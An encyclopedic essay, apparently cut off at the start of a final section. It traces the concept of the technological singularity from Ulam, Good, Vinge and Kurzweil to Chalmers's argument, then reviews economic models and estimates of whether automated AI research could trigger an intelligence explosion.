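# The Technological Singularity and Whether Recent AI Progress Meets It

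## What "singularity" has meant since 1958

The technological singularity is a supposed break in history, caused by machine intelligence, after which people could no longer understand or foresee change. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers developed the idea over about half a century, nearly always as a forecast. In 2026, some of the people who run AI companies described it as already happening. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, published that August, reports their claims and the replies of researchers, one of whom called the talk nonsense.

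Some of that disagreement is about what AI systems can do, but much of it comes from the different meanings of "singularity". Several writers have used the word for different purposes, and in ordinary use it can now mean self-improving machines, machines more intelligent than people, a future nobody can foresee, or runaway growth.

### Von Neumann, as Ulam remembered him

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), a memoir for the American Mathematical Society, Stanislaw Ulam summarized in one sentence a conversation with von Neumann, his friend and fellow mathematician, about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not continue.

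That is little material for a founding text. Ulam was paraphrasing, and his sentence doesn't make clear which of the two men chose the word. He had told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he wrote the first draft in haste (Ulam, 1957). "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics for a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Both men were mathematicians and would have known the term, but "essential" may be just an ordinary adjective here.

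In the preceding sentence of the memoir, von Neumann worries that civilisation may stop valuing abstract science and that quite different things may come to occupy the human mind. His subject was how people live and what they care about. He does not mention machine minds there, although he spent his last years on a theory of automata and took a close interest in the nervous system. A more quotable version, in which technological progress becomes "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated", circulates under his name, but those words are not in Ulam's sentence. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, repeats this version as von Neumann's "alleged" definition.

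### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British statistician, contributed the idea of machines that design better machines, though he did not call it a "singularity". In a 1959 report, a passage of which Stafforini reproduces, Good wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1962) argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a little more. They could then educate it, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Medicine would then leap ahead from month to month, and Good thought that human researchers "might have to take a back seat".

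The famous statement is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Its central passage, which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, copied out a generation later, is an argument in three steps:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
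2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument depends mainly on the second step. He needs no separate premise about machines rewriting themselves, because his definition already includes the ability to design machines. The definition does not settle whether one better design would lead to a rapid series of them, a question that the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, and others took up later. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

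He thought someone would probably build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. His expectation that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry has held up better, since today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. He declined to speculate about later machines because ultraintelligent machines would design them, and he could not say what principles they would use.

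### Vinge joins the machine to the word

Vinge taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In a 2001 interview, he said the idea came to him on a scientific panel in 1982. He thought that once an intelligence equal to the human existed, the creative impetus would no longer come from people, and what followed would be in some sense unknowable. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry includes this account and the key passage of his first article on the subject, a short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. In the article, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". As evidence, he wrote that science fiction writers could no longer extrapolate honestly to an interstellar future, and that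 anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

Ten years later, at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, Vinge gave the argument in full. Within thirty years, he said, people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and shortly afterwards the human era would end. He saw four routes:

- computers that "wake up" and surpass people;
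- large networks that do so together with their users;
- links between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

He called the networks and the human-computer links "intelligence amplification" and thought they were very likely an easier route than pure AI. The 2026 debate is almost entirely about AI, the first route.

Vinge expected a break because of speed. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, because each trial has to happen in the world. People can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran the trials faster still would be as far ahead of people as people are of animals, and they would create further minds on an even shorter time scale.

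Vinge also listed signs that the singularity was approaching. Automation would take over increasingly high-level work, leaving truly productive work to a shrinking elite. Radical ideas would become commonplace faster. He estimated that the time this took had fallen from decades when he began writing to eighteen months, though he acknowledged that he might just be losing his imagination. Other creative people would run into the same wall as science-fiction writers. The singularity would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it, and he imagined one of them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

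He also described what would happen if the singularity never came. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement. The world would have very powerful computers, but none would ever become conscious, and people would probably remember the period as a golden age and the end of progress.

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) kept to that window, which includes 2026. He based the dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he repeated a friend's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years.

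### Why Vinge thought von Neumann meant something else

Vinge quoted the sentence from Ulam's memoir. He read von Neumann as thinking of normal progress, in which people invent things faster and faster. Vinge agreed that the future would become unknowable, but thought the cause had to be the creation of something smarter than people. Without that, he wrote, there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". His thought seems to be that people can absorb only so much novelty, however much they produce, and that only a different kind of mind removes that limit.

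This difference affects what counts as evidence of a singularity. A decade of bewildering inventions by human engineers could satisfy von Neumann's description but would not satisfy Vinge's.

Vinge's own definition was less consistent than this suggests. In his 1993 essay, he calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", but a few pages later he identifies the essence as the "intellectual runaway". He evidently expected the two to arrive together. He also left open how long the transition would take. Vinge (2005) distinguished a hard takeoff, which takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors, from a soft takeoff, which lasts years and whose beginning and end people might still dispute. We would expect public argument about whether the singularity has begun both during a soft takeoff and if enthusiasts were mistaken, so the argument alone is evidence of neither.

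### What the black hole does and does not convey

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops giving usable values. One example is the function 1/(T − t), where t is the time in years and T is a fixed date. One year before T, its value is 1; a hundredth of a year before, it is 100; at T, it is undefined. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at equal intervals, gets very large but stays finite at every date.

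In physics, a singularity lies at the centre of a black hole. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains that, in physicists' models, the whole mass is compressed into so small a volume that gravity approaches infinity. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, distinguishes the singularity from the event horizon, the region where light and everything else disappears from the outside universe. The metaphor tends to blur the two. At the singularity, in the physicist Stephen Hawking's words, the laws of science and "our ability to predict the future would break down".

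Vinge's 1983 phrase refers to the centre of a black hole, but he mostly needed the event horizon, which limits what an outside observer can know. The comparison conveys that limit well but leaves out what causes it and when it arrives. It also suggests an infinite quantity, which Vinge did not intend. In his 2005 talk, he explained that in the mathematical sense some regularity is lost and nothing need become infinite, and that in the physical sense the rules profoundly change.

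The strength of the claim also varied. In a 1995 interview with the magazine *Wired*, archived by Elon University, Vinge said things were "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. By 2005 he was calling them "intrinsically less knowable" than before. The weaker claim is easier to believe and much harder to test, since most futures are hard to foresee.

### Kurzweil: a curve and a merger

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the word to a much larger public with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He also compared its influence to the pull of a black hole, writing that the coming singularity was already transforming every institution, just as a black hole alters matter still accelerating towards its event horizon. Unlike Vinge,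 who used the term for a point beyond which one cannot see, Kurzweil described a period whose effects are visible in advance.

Kurzweil bases his argument on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that technological progress is exponential because the rate of progress itself keeps rising. In Edge's *The Singularity* he said that the rate doubles every decade, that the whole twentieth century amounted to about 25 years of change at the then-current pace, and that the twenty-first will hold 20,000 years of it. The last figure follows if each decade runs at the rate reached by its end, so that the first ten years count double, the next ten fourfold, and so on up to 1,024 times, for a total of 20,460 years. If the rate climbs smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800. The exact figure matters less than the premise that "the rate of progress" can be measured on a single scale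 and is doubling.

Kurzweil based his date for the singularity mostly on hardware trends. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, finds that he extrapolated the falling price of computation to about 10¹⁷ calculations a second for $1,000 by the early 2030s, and guessed how much machine computation would severely disrupt society. Combining the two gave a date of about 2045, with a machine able to pass for human in conversation by 2029.

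In *Reinventing humanity*, an essay from the same period, Kurzweil describes people combining their brain power with computer power in a "merger of man and machine". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) critically quotes his forecast that the merger will multiply effective intelligence a billionfold by 2045. The merger would in a way answer Vinge's worry about unknowability, since a person who has merged with the machine might still keep up with it.

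The name "singularity" fits the theory awkwardly because an exponential curve contains no break. Kurzweil has written that humanity stands near the "knee" of the curve, where it turns upward, but an exponential has no special knee, since the bend moves when the scale of the graph changes. The neuroscientist Anil Seth made this objection in Live Science, pointing out that from any position on such a curve, it looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind.

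### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 people were using the word in all of these senses, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, complained that they were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He identified three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

The core claim of Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong form adds that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, and that forecasters can predict with fair precision when inventions such as AI will arrive.

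The event horizon is Vinge's. At its core is the thought that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a future shaped by better minds will differ in kind. The strong claim makes that future absolutely unpredictable. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, Yudkowsky's illustration runs, one would have to play as well as Deep Blue. (The illustration proves less than the claim needs. A spectator who could not have named one of Deep Blue's moves could still have bet sensibly on the result.)

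The intelligence explosion is Good's idea, and it is also the view Yudkowsky himself holds. Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, the process accelerates and takes intelligence far above human level before physical limits stop it. If the average is below one, the process dies out.

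The three core claims support one another, but their strong versions conflict. A forecaster might extend Moore's law, the long-running trend by which chips hold ever more transistors, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will do in 2099. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, the forecaster can't make this prediction, because it requires outguessing a superior mind. If the strong explosion claim is true, the prediction will be wrong, because researchers who think at the speed of transistors will not keep to a trend that human engineers set. The explosion and event-horizon claims are also hard to reconcile with each other, since "it will shoot up to superintelligence" is itself a prediction about what happens after smarter-than-human AI arrives.

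Yudkowsky considered the event horizon the original meaning and credited Vinge with the word. Danaylov would put Vinge equally in the explosion camp, and the 1993 essay supports this by describing two essences. Some researchers abandoned the term. Muehlhauser (2012) argued for an intelligence explosion but noted that "singularity" had become attached to several claims he would not defend.

### Four terms in current use

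Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions differ on how capable those people are. Live Science's definition requires human-level reasoning in any discipline. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Miles Brundage require AI to match the best human experts on tasks that many intelligent people would fail, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay or making a Nobel-calibre discovery.

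Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual field. This definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 1997 included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is slightly stricter, since the machine must surpass every person in every intellectual activity.

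Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, which do the same in turn, with little human help. The small human role distinguishes it from people using tools to make better tools. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that this practice is as old as flint tools, and in computing as old as compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a machine can run.

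An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug finds it, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, whereas a plain chatbot would only suggest a fix.

### The four tests

Put the definitions side by side and they ask for four different things.

| Test | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| AI improves itself in an accelerating loop | Good, and Yudkowsky's intelligence-explosion school |
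| Machines exceed people across intellectual work | Vinge in 1993, building on Good's definition |
| People can no longer follow or foresee what happens | Von Neumann, as Ulam reports him, and Vinge from 1983 on |
| Growth breaks its historical trend | Kurzweil for the pace of technology; later popular accounts for the economy |

The growth test has the weakest historical basis. Kurzweil describes a continuing trend, so a visible break in the curve would go beyond his theory and might even count against it. The economic version appears in popular summaries such as IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), where the journalist Glenn Zorpette describes superintelligent machines creating smarter ones within weeks or days and setting off "explosive economic growth". Vinge's 2005 reading list, however, includes a paper by the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette on a finite-time singularity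 in population and economic data, which he described as coming upon strangeness "from a very different direction". The test is still worth including because anyone can check economic records.

A single year could pass the self-improvement test and fail the growth test. AI systems at one company might take over nearly all of its research, with successive generations taking twelve months, then six, then three, and each improving on the last by the same margin. That would be the loop Good described. If hospitals, builders and courts adopted the new systems at their usual speed, world output could still grow by 3 per cent, as in an ordinary year.

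Most of the older writers expected any such gap to close quickly. The futurist John Smart, whose definition Danaylov reproduces, listed machines that develop autonomously, machines that surpass people in mental complexity, and self-improvement that looks instantaneous to humans. He added that if only one of these came first, the others would soon follow. That is a prediction about how fast laboratories, machines and economies affect one another, not something the definitions guarantee, and it could be false.

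## The argument for runaway machine improvement and the objections to it

Good's argument could still fail after the first better machine is built, because the gains might shrink at each step or the steps might happen too slowly to count as an explosion. Philosophers have mostly studied whether the improvements would continue. Economists have since studied how fast they would happen, and most of the present disagreement is about a few quantities in their models.

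### Chalmers's premises

David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form in 2010. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, he distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI", in his usage, is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

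1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters", which covers events such as wars and bans. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument gives much looser dates than Vinge or Kurzweil did. Chalmers thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

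Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should manage it faster. He avoids the dispute over whether such a machine would understand anything by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way.

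Whether the second premise holds depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the process to get geniuses. Simulating a brain has the same drawback, because making the copy more exact doesn't make it more intelligent than the original. Learning algorithms are extendible because engineers can improve the algorithm and train the system for longer. Today's leading AI systems come from learning algorithms, which supports this premise.

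The third premise uses Good's idea. Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. If it can design a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and each later machine can do the same, the series can eventually reach any level of intelligence. Chalmers suggests 100 times human intelligence as a possible threshold for superintelligence. At 10 per cent a step, the series would reach that level in 49 generations, so the argument doesn't need self-improvement to continue forever.

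The argument needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption and says it might fail if, for example, a 10 per cent gain led to only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence would keep rising, but would level off about 21 per cent above its starting point.

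His main reply is that small differences in design ability among people seem to produce large differences in results. Alan Turing's abilities, for example, led to the computer, while an average person's lead to nothing comparable. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because it compares people who faced the same undiscovered ideas at the same time. The worry about diminishing returns is that later designers will face ideas that are harder to discover.

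Whether gains are "proportionate" also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, and Chalmers concedes that almost any scale on which the argument works can be turned into one on which it fails, for instance by taking logarithms. He answers that only scales close to the ordinary idea of intelligence matter. He also shows that the argument can be made without the word "intelligence". It then needs some ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a correlation between that ability and others that people care about, such as doing science. That correlation is an extra assumption, since machines could become extraordinary programmers without getting much better at running a hospital.

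Chalmers defines defeaters narrowly, as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. If the term covered anything that prevented a singularity, the argument would be trivially true. Some defeaters are situational, such as disasters and resource shortages. Others are motivational: people may not want to continue, governments may forbid it, or the machines may decide that creating successors is against their own interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. He discusses resources only briefly, noting that most feedback loops in nature eventually stop for lack of them, but he expects energy and money to last for many generations of AI+. Much of the recent dispute is about the computing power that AI researchers need for experiments, a resource he doesn't single out in that discussion.

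### A model of the feedback loop

The premises are about how far machines might go and include very little about how fast. Chalmers adds a side premise that AI+ would run on faster hardware than brains, and he recalls an argument by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, which Yudkowsky put into a few lines in 1996. If computing speed doubles with every two years of a designer's working time, and the designers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months. The infinite series adds up to four years.

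Economists who study innovation use a more general equation:

dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, roughly how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvement becomes as the software gets better. If β is 0, constant effort raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, constant effort adds the same absolute amount each year, so the percentage gain shrinks.

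Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply this equation to a world in which AI does all AI research and the stock of chips is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R (and folding the constant of proportion into c) gives

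dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate of c·A^(λ−β). The result depends on whether λ exceeds β or, put another way, whether r = λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio is the returns to research: the number of times the output of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 a year. If λ−β is 0.2, then r is above 1 and the first three doublings take 0.65, 0.56 and 0.49 years. Each doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite time, and in the formula A reaches infinity at year 5, which is called a finite-time singularity. If λ equals β, then r is 1 and every doubling takes 0.69 years, which is ordinary exponential growth. If λ−β is −0.2, then r is below 1 and the first three doublings take 0.74, 0.85 and 0.98 years, so the software keeps improving but at a falling percentage rate.

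| Year | A if λ−β = 0.2 (r above 1) | A if λ−β = 0 (r equal to 1) | A if λ−β = −0.2 (r below 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 98 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 55 | 19 |
| 5 | infinite | 148 | 32 |

After one year, the runaway case is only about 12 per cent ahead of the exponential one, and nobody can measure progress in AI software that precisely. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. A single year of fast progress is therefore compatible with all three columns.

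No real system will reach the entry in the bottom row. A computation needs some minimum number of steps, each of which takes time and energy, so software can only become so efficient. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1 for this reason. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) point out that the equation would let a large enough research staff make unlimited progress in five minutes, when in fact the staff would have to wait for experiments to finish. Economists built the equation for whole economies, in which researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, and it stops describing anything real long before it reaches infinity. If r is above 1, progress should accelerate until something outside the equation limits it.

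### The forecast for 13 November 2026

An equation of this form has already led to one famous false alarm. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They fitted a growth equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the start of the Christian era to 1958. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives the equation as dN/dt = a·N^(1+k), where N is the number of people. Here k plays the same role as λ−β, and its best-fitting value was about 1. When k is 1, doubling the population also doubles its percentage growth rate.

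With constants from *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), the equation's solution for world population is about 179 billion divided by t^0.99, where t is the number of years left before late 2026. This gives about 1.5 billion people in 1900, 2.8 billion in 1960 and infinity on 13 November 2026, the date in the title. According to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the choice of day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

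The three researchers did not expect the population to become infinite. Their subtitle made the forecast conditional on population growing "as it has grown in the last two millenia", and *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) interprets the forecast as implying that the pattern of growth would change, which it began to do within a few years. The change was easy to miss at first. Willms notes that in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date, the world's population was still above the formula's forecast. The growth rate showed the change more clearly. The formula required it to rise from about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 3 per cent in 1994, but the actual rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent and then fell. For 1 January 2026, the formula gives a population of 205 billion, while the actual figure was a little over 8 billion.

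The demographic transition ended the hyperbolic growth of the human population. *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) dates the departure from the hyperbolic formula to about 1960 and discusses whether the transition was gradual or more abrupt. In the usual account, more people had meant more inventions, which made it possible to feed still more people. Then, as families became richer and more of their children survived, they chose to have fewer, so the link between having more resources and raising more children weakened before the world ran out of food or space. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* now puts the peak in world population at around 2030, although the UN's demographers do not expect one until the 2080s.

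Demographers complained early on about the formula's "suspicious simplicity" and the lack of any model behind it. They were right to object, because two thousand years of data contained almost no information about what would happen when people could choose the size of their families. Past data on AI research have a similar gap, because they come from a period in which people did the research and companies kept buying more chips.

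### Harder ideas and the size of r

The obvious reason to expect r below 1 is that researchers find the easy ideas first. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb made this case in 2020 in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Chan and colleagues summarize the paper as showing that steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has taken substantially more research labour over time.

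In the growth equation, ideas getting harder to find means that β is above zero, but only a β above λ would stop an explosion, and the first does not imply the second. Suppose a field's research staff doubles every ten years while the performance of its products doubles steadily every five. Its ideas are getting harder to find, because it needs ever more people to keep the same pace. But performance doubles twice each time research effort doubles, so r is 2. If AI took over that research and staff numbers rose in step with performance, progress would accelerate.

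In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that defenders of the hypothesis assume sustained, rapid growth in machine intelligence without the extraordinary evidence such a claim requires. His objections are that new ideas get harder to find, slow steps in research hold up fast ones, hardware is approaching physical limits, and huge increases in computing power have produced much smaller increases in what machines can do. Measuring r addresses the first objection, provided the measurements are reliable.

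Ho and Whitfill tried to estimate r by comparing growth in the number of published papers, a stand-in for research effort, with estimates of how fast AI software had improved. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and language models. For language models, the 90 per cent interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21, above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, straddle it.

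Chan and colleagues averaged these results to show what they would imply after full automation. They took λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, which puts r at about 1.4, and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months, in line with recent progress. Each later doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, software would be improving ten times as fast as it does now, and a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. About two months later, at roughly 19 months, the same series reaches infinity, which is impossible.

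The value of λ, 1.40, is also odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although researchers usually get in one another's way. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.4, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. The delay is modest, but it shows that the timing depends on λ as well as r.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge weaknesses in their data. Their count of language papers misses ideas that come from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, commonly uses "residual connections" inspired by work on computer vision. If research effort in the wider field grew more slowly than their count, the true r is higher. They also had only an average growth rate for software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

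When they measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025 instead of by papers, the result was less favourable, as the growth rates they list imply an r of about 0.95. That figure is also flawed because it leaves out research that OpenAI took from elsewhere. Still, two reasonable measures of effort put r on opposite sides of 1.

Chan and colleagues add that the published estimates may be too high because computing power and software improved together, so some of the apparent progress in software may have come from larger machines. Other omissions lower the estimates. For example, most ignore gains made after a model's main training, including better ways of connecting it to tools. Chan and colleagues consider an explosion a serious possibility but not an established one. Their paper's 22 authors include Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI.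 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who are also authors, had argued in 2025 that automating AI research could set off an explosion through software alone. Whitfill is an author of several of the main empirical papers. Agreement within so small a group is weaker evidence than the number of papers might suggest.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate several unknowns besides r: the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the limits of software, and how quickly extra researchers working in parallel stop being useful. A field with an r of 1.5 could still produce only a short explosion if it were already close to its limits.

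### More machines or better machines

The model also assumes that doubling A is like doubling the number of researchers. That is reasonable when software becomes more efficient, because a company can then run twice as many copies. The comparison is much less clear when the new system can do something the old one couldn't. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Cleverer researchers might be worth far more than extra ones, which would raise r in practice. But intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency, so r is lower if intelligence is the output to measure.

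*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements in efficiency from improvements in capability in a model of AI research. The research consists of many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. Better technology produces more research per unit of computing power and also reduces the share of tasks that require people, but the two effects can differ in strength. If efficiency rises quickly and the human share hardly changes, a company's artificial workforce keeps growing but has to wait for the same few people to finish their tasks.

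*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also includes a shortage of human labour among the bottlenecks that could weaken the effect of more capable AI on the search for better algorithms. Estimating how much people slow down a partly automated laboratory requires arithmetic and measurements from inside the companies. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical paper from July 2026 by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, which found that an explosion could in principle occur even if some tasks resist automation, provided that software and hardware research were both automated quickly enough. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation.

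Some steps also take time no matter who does them. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every generation needed a full training run of that length, at most four generations would fit in a year, whatever the value of r. Developers can partly avoid the wait by improving an existing model after its main training, or by finding methods that need less training to reach the same level. It is unclear how far either approach can go.

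### Whether computing power sets the limit

The most important dispute is about whether the need for experiments would limit a software-only explosion, in which the number of artificial researchers multiplies while the number of chips stays the same. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. If a laboratory had a million times as many researchers and the same chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run tests.

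Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, frame the question in terms of the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing power by choosing experiments more carefully or learning from small ones, and an explosion requires the familiar condition that λ is above β. If σ is below 1, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing, and an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible. If it were true, a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

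The estimate of σ uses 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily substitute computing power for researchers should then buy much more computing power per employee. The companies did so, and the estimate was 2.58, high enough to leave an explosion possible.

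Whitfill and Wu then redefined one input, assuming that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even as each unit of computing got cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more thinking without more experiments produces no progress. The same 27 observations can therefore be consistent with an explosion or nearly rule one out, depending on what counts as an experiment.

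Better statistics alone will not fix the problems with these data, because the companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that research computing was a third of training computing for every company and year. That assumption forces the number of frontier experiments to stay constant. They warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result.

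Other evidence gives the second version some support. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Henry Josephson reports that his team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithmic improvements most valuable at large scale also need the most computing power to find and validate. The transformer's advantage, for example, is large in big training runs but relatively small in little ones, so a laboratory restricted to small experiments could easily have missed it. However, researchers already use small training runs to predict some properties of large ones, and AI systems might learn to do this much better.

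In the intermediate case, σ is exactly 1, and limited computing power slows research without stopping it. Only labour's share of the contribution then counts towards the feedback loop. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the contribution, so they cut r to a third of its measured value. This lowers their central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between roughly 0.4 and 0.6. Because these are all below 1, the loop dies out.

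A good reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. If the numbers of experiments and researchers both grow as A rises, the bottleneck does not get worse, and λ above β is again enough. This reply works as long as researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed difficulty. It fails if they have to test ideas near the frontier, because the same gain in efficiency enlarges the frontier model as much as it extends the research budget. Whitfill and Wu make this point about their second version. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large an experiment has to be before researchers can trust its result.

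Laboratories could investigate that directly. Ho and Whitfill propose giving randomly chosen groups of researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. They also propose testing how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few organisations could afford the largest tests, and most of them have commercial reasons to keep the results private.

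Even if computing power eventually limits progress, a great deal of acceleration might come first. Davidson works through the economists' version of the bottleneck argument in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* With one plausible-looking choice of σ, about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of at most about 30. Growth would never run away, but a laboratory working at that ceiling would make a year's progress at today's pace in about twelve days. The evidence for a true runaway on fixed hardware is weak, since it requires both a high r and easy substitution. A large but limited burst requires much less, and during its first year or two it could be very hard to distinguish from a runaway.

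## The case that the singularity has begun

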